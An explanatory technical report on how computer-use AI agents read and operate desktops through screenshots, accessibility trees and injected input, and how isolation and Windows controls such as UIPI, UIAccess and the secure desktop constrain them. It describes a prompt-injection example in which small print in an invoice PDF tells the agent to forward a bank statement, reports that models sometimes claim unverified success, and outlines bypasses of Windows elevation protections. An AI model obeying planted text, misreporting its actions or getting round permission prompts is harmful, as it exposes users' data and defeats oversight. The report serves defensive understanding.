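# Accessibility interfaces and isolated desktops as ways to control computer-use agents

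## How software agents see and operate a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates programs through their graphical interface, reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Companies build such agents mainly for software that has no API, an interface that lets other programs call it directly. GitHub (2026), which gave its coding assistant Copilot this ability in October, lists "legacy and GUI-only software" among the uses. Where a direct connection exists, it usually works better. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for the company's desktop assistant, ranks connectors to services such as Gmail first, the browser second and the screen last, because working through the screen is slower and more error-prone.

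Much of the technology that computer-use agents rely on predates them and was built for disabled people. Assistive technology is software that helps disabled people use a computer, such as screen readers that speak what is on the display, voice control, and switch input for people who can press only a button or two. This software has to work with every program on the machine, so the operating system provides an accessibility interface through which it can read and operate them. The interface exposes the accessibility tree, a structured list of a program's windows, buttons and text, with their names, roles and available actions. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) reports that screen readers have depended on this layer for three decades and describes AI agents as a second class of consumer for the same information.

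The example from here on is an agent that copies the amount 1,240.00 from an open PDF of a supplier's invoice into a form in an accounting program, then presses Submit. Businesses do give agents this job. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* includes a sample instruction to open an invoice PDF, fill in a form from it and submit the form, with "no confirmation needed".

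### One turn of the loop

The AI model has no direct connection to the computer, so a program written by the developer runs between the two. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a reference page for developers building on its Claude models, describes the cycle this program runs, called the agent loop. For the invoice, the loop goes roughly like this. The program captures the screen and sends the image to the model along with the task. The model replies with a request, such as a left click 640 pixels across and 410 down, where the Amount field appears in the image. The program performs the click, captures the screen again and sends the new image. The model can now check that the cursor is in the right field, and it requests that the program type "1240.00". The program does so and sends another image, the model requests a click on Submit, and the next image shows the confirmation message. The loop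 ends when the model replies in plain text without requesting another action.

Anthropic gives the model 17 possible actions. Most are mouse and keyboard actions, such as clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and holding down a key. The rest let it wait, take a screenshot, get the cursor's position, or zoom in on a region at full resolution. Zooming matters because developers often shrink screenshots before sending them, which can make small details disappear, such as a decimal point on an invoice. If a screenshot has been shrunk, the program must also scale the model's coordinates back up, or the click will land in the wrong place.

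The model may return several actions at once, which Anthropic calls a batch. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure, so the results show the model which steps ran. But one batch can both type the amount and click Submit, without a new check of the screen in between. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to ask for confirmation before each action in the batch. OpenAI's developer guide recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that operate the mouse and keyboard. A script can contain loops and conditions, and a person asked to approve it has to read code.

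The guide also warns that when a request is marked "completed", the model has only finished composing it, and the developer's program still has to carry it out. A record of the model's requests therefore doesn't show what happened on the machine. The model's own account can be wrong too. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after every step.

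A task can take many such turns. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 300 tasks across desktop systems, phones and the web. People needed 67.54 interaction steps per task on average, compared with 15 on an older benchmark, OSWorld. The best agent tested, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of the tasks, while people completed 77.3%. All three frontier models beat people on Linux, but the best result on macOS was more than 25 points below the human one. People will leave agents this capable to work alone, even though they still fail nearly a third of these long tasks.

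### Screenshots and the accessibility tree

Two common ways for an agent to find out what is on the screen are screenshots and the accessibility tree. The model interprets a screenshot much as it would a photograph, and this works with any program that draws something on the display. Shen and colleagues used only screenshots in all their reported experiments, although their software also supports the accessibility tree and a combination of both. They chose screenshots because these are available on every platform, whereas the tree varies from program to program and may be incomplete or missing.

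A screenshot lacks structure. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), which describes a tool that gives agents access to the accessibility interface, uses the example of the word "Send", which a screenshot can show without revealing whether it belongs to a working button. In the accessibility tree, the Submit button would appear as an entry with the role "button", the name "Submit", a state such as enabled or greyed out, a position on the screen and a list of supported actions, such as "press". An agent can read that entry as text. After filling in the Amount field, it can also compare the stored value with the one it meant to enter, without having to recognise digits in an image.

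When MacStories, a site about Apple software, tried the computer-use feature of OpenAI's Codex in April 2026, the agent worked mainly from the accessibility tree and used screenshots and coordinate clicks as a fallback. MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature* credits this approach with giving Codex more precise control than its rivals, but also describes output so deeply nested that the item the agent needs may be 20 levels down. Other products combine the two sources from the start. GitHub's Copilot, for example, reads both a program's accessible content and its visual appearance.

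The choice of source also determines how much an agent sees. A screenshot of the whole desktop includes the invoice, the accounting form, and the half-covered email window behind them.

### Injected input and a control's own action

Agents also have two ways to act on the screen. One is input injection, which means sending mouse or keyboard events from software as if they came from a physical device. The agent's program requests a click at a given point from the operating system, and the click goes to whatever is at that point. Typed text goes to whichever field has "focus", meaning it is currently receiving keyboard input. If a reminder window pops up over the accounting form between the screenshot and the click, the click lands on the reminder.

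One sample program in OpenAI's guide allows the agent to click only one control. The code checks that the requested point lies inside that control when it approves the click, and again just before clicking, because the page may have changed in the meantime.

Alternatively, the agent can use the accessibility interface to ask a control to perform its own action. It finds the entry for Submit in the tree and requests "press", without moving the pointer or needing to know where the button is. In *Tactile*, Liu and colleagues prefer this route, then clicks on recognised text. They use purely visual control for interfaces such as drawing canvases and remote desktops, whose contents the tree often omits.

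An agent can perceive the screen through one interface and act through another. It can locate the Submit button in a screenshot and then press it through the accessibility tree, or find the button in the tree and inject a click at its listed position. A supervisor reading the log can understand a request to press the button named "Submit" in a particular window without other records, but needs a picture of the screen at that moment to interpret a click at 640, 655.

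### The user's session and a separate desktop

An agent can work in the user's logged-in desktop session, with their open programs, files and website logins. Or it can have its own desktop in another login session, a container (a walled-off environment on a shared machine) or a virtual machine.

In late 2026, the agents that work in the user's session on both macOS and Windows include GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic's Claude in Cowork and Claude Code. On a Mac, they need two permissions from the user. According to *Computer Use*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex feature, Screen Recording lets Codex see a program, and Accessibility lets it click, type and navigate. Each product also separately asks for approval of each program.

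Sharing a desktop session with an agent is convenient, but it complicates attribution, which means establishing whether a recorded action came from the person, the agent or another program. According to jxnl.co's *three ways codex can use a computer* (2026), Codex works in the background on a Mac while the person carries on, but takes over the active desktop on Windows. Claude also uses background windows on recent versions of macOS, and generally waits if the person is typing. If the accounts show that 12,400.00 was submitted at 10:14, when the bookkeeper and the agent were both working in the session, the accounting program's records may not show who or what submitted it.

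An override is a person's ability to pause, stop or take over from an agent while it works. OpenAI promises Codex users that they can do so at any time. A trusted path is a channel between the person and the operating system that other software can neither imitate nor operate. OpenAI says that Codex cannot approve the system's security and privacy prompts or authenticate as an administrator. Such prompts need a trusted path because an agent that could answer them could grant itself permission.

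Agents with their own desktops are just as common. Anthropic's sample set-up for developers runs in a container with an in-memory virtual display and a few Linux programs, such as Firefox and LibreOffice. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer, according to Riley's September report, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). Microsoft rents out Windows desktops in its data centres, called Cloud PCs, and its Windows 365 for Agents service makes them available to agents. Marcussen's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) explains that an agent takes a Cloud PC from a pool, does its task and returns the machine, which the service then resets. Agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making business agents, can use these machines, according to Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026).

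### Ambient authority and prompt injection

The invoice task needs only one PDF and one form, but an agent that does it in the bookkeeper's session can also reach her mail, her other files, and perhaps a browser tab where she has signed in to the company's bank. Nobody decided that copying an amount should require access to the bank. Such access is called ambient authority, meaning power an agent has only because it works where the user's files, logins and permissions are already available.

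Websites do little to limit what an agent can do. OpenAI warns that sites may treat an agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's own account. Product rules help, but they do not fully cover the ways desktop programs are connected. Anthropic says there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". In its example, the user has let Claude use the mail program but not the Chrome browser, and Claude clicks a link in a message that opens in Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening.

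Ambient authority matters more because agents can follow instructions that don't come from their users. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or window that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Microsoft's FAQ on computer use describes it as hidden commands in screenshots, web pages or other inputs. For example, the supplier's PDF might include a line in small type saying that the amount has changed, or that whoever processes the invoice should also forward the latest bank statement. A bookkeeper would find that odd, but a model receives both the user's request and the line in the PDF as text to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

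Anthropic trains its models to resist false instructions that appear on the screen. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that scan each screenshot for signs of such instructions. When a classifier flags one, the system steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. OpenAI sets out the principle in its guide that text on the screen cannot grant permission. Neither company treats these defences as sufficient, and both tell developers to isolate the agent as well. Isolation helps because a false instruction to forward a bank statement does harm only if the agent can access the statement.

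A separate desktop helps with this because it starts with none of the user's files or logins. But to submit the invoice, the agent must sign in to the accounting program, so someone has to supply a password. Anthropic cautions that using programs that require a login raises the risk of a bad outcome from prompt injection. The login can also give the agent more access than the task needs. By default, a Copilot Studio agent runs with the credentials of the person who built it, and Microsoft warns that anyone the builder shares the agent with can then act with the builder's access on that machine.

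### The central difficulty

A blind bookkeeper can enter an invoice with a screen reader, which finds the Amount field in the accessibility tree, speaks its name, and presses Submit on her command. To work in every program she might need, including those whose developers never considered screen readers, the accessibility interface must reach nearly any window or button. It must also act with her full authority, because she is the one acting. An agent she approves gets the same access, as does malware that tricks her into approving it. The accounting program can't distinguish between them because it receives only a press on Submit, with no indication of the reason for it.

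On a Mac, agents that work only from screenshots still need the Accessibility permission to click and type, so a stricter rule for that permission would stop them too.

Assistive technology, malware and agents can all use the accessibility interface, so any restriction on it affects all three. An operating system that refuses access to unfamiliar programs will block some malware, but it will also block a new agent or a screen reader written by a lone volunteer. If it makes an exception for assistive technology, it has to decide which programs qualify, and developers of both malware and agents have a reason to present their programs as assistive technology. An agent on a separate desktop doesn't need access to the user's programs, but access to those programs, already open and signed in, is often the reason for using a computer-use agent at all.

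## Reading and clicking through the accessibility tree

An agent can find an accounting program's Submit button in the accessibility tree only if the program has put it there. Windows, macOS and Linux each have their own accessibility interface, but all three work in much the same way. A program publishes a description of its controls, a client such as a screen reader or an agent requests the parts it needs, and the program carries out the actions the client requests.

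### How a button gets into the tree

On Windows the interface is UI Automation. Each control has a provider, a piece of code that describes the control and responds to requests about it. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Providers Overview*, Microsoft supplies providers for the standard controls in its main toolkits, so a developer who builds the invoice form from ordinary text fields and buttons gets a usable tree without writing any providers. If the developer draws a custom Amount field, they have to write a provider for it.

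The same split exists on macOS, where clients use an interface named AXUIElement. Apple's AppKit toolkit supplies descriptions of its own controls, and Apple's *Accessibility Programming Guide for OS X* makes developers responsible for describing custom ones. On Linux, the interface is AT-SPI. GTK (2020), whose toolkit supplies the windows and buttons of many Linux programs, explains that programs and clients exchange messages over an "accessibility bus". Each control is an object on this bus, and the program sends a signal when the control changes.

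To find Submit on Windows, a client starts at the desktop, the root of the tree, and searches downward for a button with that name. Microsoft's *UI Automation Clients Overview* describes a core service that passes requests between the client and the provider, which never communicate directly. The client can fetch each property from the provider as needed, or ask the service to collect several at once and keep copies. Copies save time because each separate request has to cross from one program to another, but they can go out of date. The service also hides differences between toolkits. In an example from Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview*, three toolkits store a button's caption under different property names, but a client always receives it as "Name".

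A much simplified tree for the invoice form might look like this, with invented details:

```
window "New invoice"
  text field  "Supplier"   value "Harlow Paper"
  text field  "Amount"     value "1,240.00"   centre 640, 410
  button      (no name)                       centre 780, 410
  button      "Submit"     enabled            centre 640, 655   action: press
```

The button without a name shows a paperclip, so anyone who can see the form can guess that clicking it attaches the PDF. Apple's *Accessibility Objects and the Accessibility Hierarchy*, a retired guide to an older version of the macOS interface, notes that a screen reader can announce an icon button with no description only as "button", and an agent that reads the tree gets no more information than that.

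Real accessibility trees are far bigger. In *Screen2AX*, Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 192 elements on a macOS screen, nested seven levels deep, compared with about 22 elements and three levels on a phone.

### Pressing Submit and clicking where Submit is

To press a button through the tree, the client looks up which actions the element supports and requests one. On Windows, the client requests Invoke, which Microsoft's *IInvokeProvider::Invoke method (uiautomationcore.h)* defines as activating a control's "single, unambiguous action". On macOS, it requests the press action. On Linux, each element has a numbered list of actions, and the client calls DoAction with the number of the one it wants, as documented in Ubuntu's *org.a11y.atspi.Action*.

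These actions are generic. A Print button has a "press" action but no "print" action, and Apple's guide says that the program should respond to an action just as it would to the mouse or keyboard. The tree therefore shows an agent that it can press a Submit button, but the button's name is the only clue to what pressing it will do.

A successful reply doesn't mean the invoice went through, either. Microsoft requires Invoke to return immediately, because a button that opens a dialog could otherwise leave the client stuck until somebody closed it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hybrid Computer Use* that on Linux, AT-SPI likewise confirms only that the program received the request, not that the intended change occurred. Microsoft's *Invoke Control Pattern* also warns that an element can disappear from the tree as soon as a client invokes it, as Submit would if the form closed. An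 agent therefore has to read the window again and look for a confirmation.

A coordinate click skips all this, and if nothing has changed since the agent last looked, the result is the same.

If the bookkeeper drags the accounting window to the right while the model is still generating its reply, a press sent through the accessibility tree still works, but a click lands where Submit used to be, possibly on the email window behind.

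A press sent through the accessibility tree can often reach a button that another window covers, while a click can't. Some tools, including CUA Driver, an open-source tool that Wang and colleagues used as their baseline, depend on this to work in the background while a person uses another window. It won't work everywhere, because Microsoft's *InvokePattern.Invoke Method* lists an error for controls that are "hidden or blocked".

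Agents have more trouble when the program's own dialog is in the way. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), which proposes a shorter text version of the tree, describes a flight-booking task that began with a privacy notice. An agent using the ordinary tree didn't recognise that the notice blocked the page, and kept trying to use the controls behind it. An agent using screenshots recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. The agent identified the right controls only with the shortened version, which kept the notice distinct from the page behind it.

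Wrong labels cause a different kind of error. A developer might copy the Submit button to make a "Save draft" button and change the visible caption but forget the accessible name. The tree then lists two buttons named Submit, and an agent relying on it may press the wrong one, while an agent reading the screenshot would see two different captions. If the tree lists the wrong screen position for a button, an agent can still press it through the accessibility interface, but an agent that clicks at the listed position will click in the wrong place.

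Software can catch some of these mistakes before they happen. HCU, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, looks up each tree reference in the live program immediately before acting. If the control is gone or another has replaced it, HCU blocks the action and doesn't substitute a control with a similar name. Before a coordinate click, it checks whether the arrangement of windows has changed since the last screenshot. If it has, HCU blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. The check doesn't cover what is inside the windows, so a click could presumably still land in the wrong place on a form that has scrolled since the screenshot.

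A program can also look up an element from its position on the screen. Apple's *Hit-Testing and Keyboard Focus* describes a request for the deepest element at a given point, which a developer could use to add names to a log of clicks. The deepest element may not be the one that accepts the click, however. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, matched about 26,000 recorded taps on Android phones to elements in this way. In 44% of cases the deepest element was only part of something tappable, such as the caption inside a button, and in another 18% the tree listed neither that element nor anything containing it as accepting taps.

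### What a screenshot loses

Screenshots avoid the labelling problem because the agent sees what the person sees, but usually in less detail. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shrinks a screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro from 3456×2234 pixels to roughly 1372×887 before sending it to the model, according to its documentation for screen control, *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Each pixel the model receives covers about six on the display, and a decimal point five pixels wide would shrink to two. Users can't change the target size, and Anthropic advises them to enlarge small text in the program itself.

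Screenshot resolution does affect results. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering work, ran 100 tasks with screenshots at one fifth, three fifths and full native resolution, and all three models tested scored best at full resolution. Lower resolution would probably reduce scores less on invoices, because engineering drawings contain finer detail than most business forms.

Shrinking the screenshot also adds another set of coordinates to track. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) documents a set-up in which the prompt instructs the model to leave the conversion to the surrounding program. On a high-resolution Mac, coordinates can be in screenshot pixels, display pixels, or the "points" macOS uses to measure the screen. Liu and colleagues treat mixing these up as a common cause of failure, and their tool Tactile converts all coordinates to points before passing them to the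 model.

The image leaves out some information, such as rows that have scrolled out of view. Some tools run text recognition on the image to locate words. According to Liu and colleagues, this works less well with low contrast, unusual fonts, overlapping windows and buttons that show only an icon.

### Why trees are incomplete, stale or misleading

Most gaps in the tree come from developers who never filled it in. Muryn and colleagues had people inspect the trees of 99 popular free Mac programs. The raters judged 36% complete, 46% partial and 18% absent, meaning the tree was empty or held only the window's close and resize buttons. In a random sample of 452 programs, about three in ten had complete trees. These figures are generous, because the raters checked whether elements were present, correctly placed and sensibly grouped, but not whether they had useful descriptions.

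Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how often these descriptions are missing on Android. They analysed AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of phone screens and recorded tasks that researchers use to train and test agents. Of the elements that needed a written description, 43% had none. For input controls, such as text fields and checkboxes, the figure was 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name. So the agent in the invoice example would be most likely to lack a label for the field it has to fill in. These figures are upper limits, because the tree doesn't show whether an image is decorative or meaningful, and a screen reader can sometimes take a name from a nearby label. Phones also differ from desktops, but on both, a description is missing when nobody has written it.

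Users don't seem to push developers to add descriptions. In Rico, a collection of apps from 2017, apps rated above 4.5 had descriptions on 17.6% of the elements that needed them, compared with 19.4% for apps rated below 3.5.

Other gaps are technical. *UFO2* (2025), which describes an agent system for Windows, reports that some older or custom-built programs draw important controls with toolkits that bypass UI Automation entirely. Wang and colleagues point out that a long list may contain only the rows on display, because the program creates the others as the user scrolls. On Linux, a program may publish nothing until a setting on the accessibility bus indicates that a client is present. A screen reader, for example, turns this setting on when it starts, according to *AT SPI2*, a technical page on the interface. An agent that finds an empty tree on Linux may only need to do the same.

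The entries a tree does contain can also be wrong. Muryn and colleagues describe entries that stay in the tree after the control has vanished from the screen, buttons that have the wrong role because developers built them out of table cells, and positions that don't match the display. Controls can also change between the time the agent reads the tree and the time it acts. A program may replace the Submit button with an identical one when the form refreshes, and a reference to the old button then no longer works.

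Computer vision can fill some of the gaps in an accessibility tree. *UFO2* runs a visual detector alongside UI Automation and adds the controls the tree has missed, discarding any detection that overlaps a known control by more than 10%. Muryn and colleagues build a whole tree from one screenshot, using one model to find the elements, another to describe them and a third to group them. Their trees scored 77% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented elements. On their own set of Mac tasks, agents did 2.2 times as well with these trees as with the ones the programs supplied, which suggests that the supplied trees were poor.

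### Comparing the methods

Early desktop agents already combined the accessibility tree with screenshots and injected clicks. Wang and colleagues describe a baseline for the original OSWorld benchmark of 2024 in which the agent received a screenshot with numbered marks on the controls. The numbers came from the accessibility tree, but when the model chose one, the program converted it to coordinates and injected a click there instead of acting through the tree.

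Researchers have since compared the methods more directly, but their results don't fully agree. *A11y-Compressor* compared screenshots with a text version of the tree on the same tasks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared the tree alone with the tree plus a screenshot, in about 105 runs of each on a web calendar. *EngiWorld* compared screenshots alone with screenshots plus the tree on 100 tasks. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 three times through 361 OSWorld tasks on Linux, removing one source at a time. Their agent could also write code and use the command line in every condition.

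| Comparison | Tree | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A11y-Compressor*, success rate | 15.6% | 7.0% | not tested |
| *It's a TRAP!*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, success rate | 12.5% | not tested | 8.6% |
| *EngiWorld*, GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark score | not tested | 29.8 | 29.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with code, mean score | 66.08% | 62.79% | 65.59% |

The agents in the first two rows failed at nearly everything, and the difference in the second row is well within chance. *EngiWorld* found that adding the tree helped one model, Kimi K3, and hurt another, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The extra text may distract more than it helps because much of the work in engineering software happens on a drawing canvas, which the tree tends to leave out.

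The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the most informative of the four because it used a recent model and repeated runs. Taking away the tree lowered the score in every run, by 2.4 to 3.4 points. Taking away screenshots and mouse input made no consistent difference to the score, although the agent needed 12% more steps. The agent could often get around a gap in the tree by editing a file directly, so this result doesn't mean that agents can do without vision in general. Editing a file wouldn't help with an accounting program that keeps its data on a company server.

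In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave four models the same choice of tools. GPT-5.4 used the tree for 80% of its desktop calls, Grok 4.7 for 68% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 51%. Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and injected input for 94% of its calls and still scored 71.62%, higher than GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so a strong model can evidently do well while hardly using the tree. The other three often used one channel to observe the screen and the other to act. In one recorded task in the image editor GIMP, GPT-5.4 typed a value into a field through the tree, but the tree didn't show the change. A screenshot confirmed that the value was there, and the model then pressed OK through the tree.

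Tactile uses this kind of mixture in a fixed order, with the tree first, then recognised text, then vision. Liu and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's Codex on a set of macOS tasks, counting a task as a success if the agent finished it within 100 steps. Tactile raised the success rate from 41.1% to 50.0%. Where the important controls had good accessibility data, the rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3%, and where they didn't, from 27.8% to 33.3%. One would expect this larger gain with good data if most of the improvement came from the tree, but Tactile also adds text recognition and shortens the model's input, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error.

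Liu and colleagues also tested Tactile with four agents on a subset of 96 tasks, where the gains ranged from 2 points for Goose to 11 for Codex. These gains are weaker evidence because each task's score with Tactile is the best of three results, one of which is the run without it. The score therefore can't fall below the baseline, and two extra attempts would probably raise it a little even if Tactile did nothing. Liu and colleagues call the score an upper bound.

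Tactile's records may matter more than the scores to anyone supervising an agent. For each operation, Tactile stores what the agent observed, which target it selected and whether that target came from the tree, text recognition or vision. It also records how it carried out the action and what evidence it found afterwards that the action had worked, and it notes when that evidence is weak. If the agent enters the wrong amount, a developer can check whether the Amount field was missing from the tree, whether Tactile had filtered it out, or whether the agent chose the right field and the typing failed.

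The tree can also be large and slow to generate. In a recorded task of scheduling a Zoom meeting, Tactile had 52 candidate controls at the start and 468 once the date picker was open. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) studied agents' speed and found that having to generate the tree made them much slower in programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice office suite. The tree could also add thousands of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) to each step. Better software can make this text much shorter. For one window of the note-taking program Obsidian, Wang and colleagues cut it from 30,526 tokens to 1,237.

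Benchmarks differ in whether they give agents the accessibility tree as well as screenshots. *RiOSWorld* (2025), which tests agents for risky behaviour, uses screenshots alone because preliminary trials found them sufficient and cheaper. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which covers data-science work, gives agents both. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) found that the tree generally gave better results on hospital paperwork, but made screenshots its main condition, noting that such structured data is often unavailable in real deployments.

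Benchmarks may also overstate how well the accessibility tree works. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the icon buttons people tapped while recording tasks had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than the other icon buttons on the screens they visited. In real use, an agent may have to press those other buttons.

### What vision does and does not free an agent from

An agent that works only from screenshots doesn't need the accounting program's developer to have named the Amount field. It can also use a twenty-year-old program that exposes no accessibility tree, and restrictions on reading the tree wouldn't stop it from seeing the screen.

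An agent that sees through screenshots still has to send its clicks to the system as software-generated input. Malware can send such input too, so an operating system has reason to control it whether or not the program sending it reads the accessibility tree. This is why Claude Code needs the Accessibility permission on a Mac even though it relies on screenshots to see the screen.

Without the accessibility tree, the agent also depends more on the state of the desktop. The form has to be visible and stay in place until the click arrives, and neither is guaranteed when the agent shares the desktop with a bookkeeper.

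Adding a screenshot doesn't protect the agent from prompt injection either, because the agent can read a false instruction in the supplier's PDF as easily in an image as in text. In the web-calendar experiment, attacks succeeded in 8.7% of runs with the tree alone and 10.5% with a screenshot added, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

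## Windows: blocked input between programs and the exception for assistive software

Whether an agent on Windows can press Submit also depends on which programs Windows allows to send input to which others. Windows sends a program a message for each keystroke and click, and programs can also send messages to one another's windows, for example to change the text in a field. Until Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007, any program on a person's desktop could send messages to any other program's windows.

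### Shatter attacks

This did little harm while every program on the desktop had the same rights. A program that could already delete the person's files gained nothing by getting a word processor to do it. But several Windows services, background programs that belong to the operating system, also ran on the person's desktop with complete control of the machine.

In *Exploiting the Win32 API*, Paget (2002) presented what Paget believed to be the first public example of a new class of attack, later called the shatter attack. In this kind of attack, a program with few rights sends a message to a privileged program's window to make the privileged program act for it. The attacker first had to log in and run a program, so the risk was mainly to workstations and to servers that many people logged in to.

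Microsoft at first denied that Windows had a design flaw. In *Information About Reported Architectural Flaw in Windows* (September 2002), the company agreed that the attack worked but blamed the individual services. It explained that all services on the desktop were "peers" by design, so each effectively had the rights of the most privileged one there. Microsoft had warned developers since 1994 to keep privileged services off the desktop, but admitted that a few of its own services broke this rule.

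By December, Microsoft had partly changed its position. In *Flaw in Windows WM_TIMER Message Handling Could Enable Privilege Elevation* (2002), it conceded that a privileged program can safely share a desktop with others if it checks every request before acting. One type of message, used for timers, made such checks useless until Microsoft patched the flaw. The patch also tightened security in several of Microsoft's own services. Programs on the same desktop could still send each other ordinary messages, so a privileged program's safety depended on its developer's checks.

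### Integrity levels and the four pairs

Windows Vista made it normal for programs with different privileges to share a desktop. Under its User Account Control, even an administrator's programs start with ordinary rights. When a program needs more, Windows shows a prompt, and if the user agrees, the program runs "elevated", with administrator rights. Microsoft added User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) to stop ordinary programs from taking over elevated ones, according to the security research team Google Project Zero (2026). Vista also moved services off the user's desktop.

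UIPI relies on integrity levels, labels that Windows attaches to running programs to show how far to trust them. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* describes four main levels: low, medium, high and system. Ordinary programs run at medium, elevated ones at high, and services at system. Programs that their developers have chosen to restrict, such as Internet Explorer in Protected Mode, run at low.

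A program normally inherits its rights from the program that started it. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that the Windows shell, which displays the desktop and starts the programs a person opens, has only ordinary rights. An agent that the bookkeeper opens from the Start menu therefore runs at medium integrity, like her accounting program.

UIPI compares the levels of the sender and the receiver. Four pairs show how it works:

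| Sender | Receiver | Can the sender click and type? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (medium) | Accounting program (medium) | Yes |
| Agent (medium) | Elevated installer (high) | No |
| Elevated installer (high) | Accounting program (medium) | Yes |
| Restricted browser (low) | Accounting program (medium) | No |

In the first pair the levels are equal, so UIPI lets the agent submit the invoice. In the second, UIPI stops the agent from pressing the installer's buttons, because otherwise any program could install software by operating an installer that the person had approved for another purpose. The installer can send input to the accounting program, since a program with administrator rights could do as much damage in other ways. The browser runs at a lower level than the accounting program, so a malicious web page that takes control of the browser can't use it to fill in the form.

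The same rule covers input injection. According to Microsoft's reference page *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, a program can use the function to inject mouse and keyboard events only into programs at an equal or lower integrity level.

An agent may not be able to tell that UIPI has blocked its input. When UIPI blocks a window message, Windows discards it but reports success to the sender. Injected input fails when blocked, but the error doesn't identify UIPI as the cause. An agent that tries to press Next in an elevated installer may therefore find only that the screen hasn't changed. Its log would show a click, and perhaps several retries.

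Under UIPI, all programs on the desktop still share the clipboard and the screen, and a lower-level program can generally read a higher-level window's text. An agent can presumably see an elevated window in a screenshot, even though it can't click there. A lower-level program can also paint over a higher-level program's window, which is a risk for prompts that ask a person to approve something.

### Why assistive technology needed an exception

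Suppose the blind bookkeeper has an administrator account and approves an installer. Her screen reader runs at medium integrity and the installer at high. Under UIPI alone, the screen reader couldn't read the installer's window properly or press its buttons, so she couldn't use the installer she had approved.

Microsoft's solution was UIAccess, a special right that lets assistive technology cross the barrier. A program has to meet these conditions to get it:

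- **Declaration.** The program's manifest, a block of settings that Windows reads when it starts the program, must request UIAccess.
- **Signature.** The program must have a digital signature that Windows can trace to a certificate authority the computer trusts. This identifies the publisher and reveals any later change to the file.
- **Location.** The program must be in a folder that only administrators can change, such as Program Files. Otherwise an ordinary program could tamper with the files around it.

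An administrator can turn off the location rule, but Windows still checks the signature, according to *User Account Control*, Microsoft's reference to the related security settings. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program that requires UI* (2012) explains that the conditions are strict because UIAccess bypasses UIPI.

If a program qualifies, Windows starts it without asking for consent. Project Zero points out that a person might otherwise be unable to start the tool they need to answer the prompt. The program can then bring its own window to the front, send input to other programs and read what the person types in programs at any level. A screen reader needs to detect keystrokes in every program because its commands are keystrokes, but a program that steals passwords could also use this access.

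Microsoft's documents disagree about which windows a UIAccess program can control. Its Vista design document says such a program can send input to any application window. Microsoft's current *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* says this depends on who starts the program. One started by an administrator runs at high integrity and can operate elevated windows, while one started by a standard user runs slightly above medium integrity and can't. If the current document is right, a blind employee without administrator rights may be unable to use her screen reader in a program that the IT department has elevated for her.

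None of the conditions requires a program to help disabled people. Microsoft's guidance reserves UIAccess for assistive technology, but Project Zero notes that any code-signing certificate the computer trusts is enough, and that Microsoft doesn't have to countersign it. A company that sells an agent could probably meet all the technical conditions. Its agent could then also operate elevated programs, even though the invoice task needs only an ordinary one.

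The exception has led to security weaknesses. Project Zero found nine ways around Administrator Protection, a Windows 11 feature meant to replace User Account Control, and traced five of them to UIAccess. Microsoft fixed all nine. UIAccess programs under Administrator Protection also no longer run as the user's ordinary account, which removes a connection that several of the bypasses relied on. CHIP Online's *Windows 11'de “yönetici” olmak artık eskisi gibi çalışmayacak* (2026) reported in September that the feature was nearing general availability.

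### The secure desktop

UIPI alone can't fully protect the prompt that asks whether to elevate a program. Programs share the screen, so one could draw misleading text over the prompt. Microsoft's *User Account Control* describes another attack, in which malware hides the real mouse pointer and draws a false one some distance away, so that a user who thinks she is clicking elsewhere actually clicks Allow.

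Windows therefore shows the prompt on a separate desktop by default. In Windows, a desktop is a container with its own windows and display surface. There can be several, but only one at a time is visible and receives the person's input. When a program requests administrator rights, Windows switches to the secure desktop, which shows the prompt in front of a dimmed picture of the ordinary desktop. Windows switches back after the person chooses Yes or No.

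Only trusted system processes can run on the secure desktop. An agent runs on the ordinary desktop, where the prompt's buttons don't exist, so it can't click them. It also can't paint over the prompt or move a false pointer across it. OpenAI says Codex cannot approve security prompts, and on Windows the operating system enforces this unless someone has changed the default.

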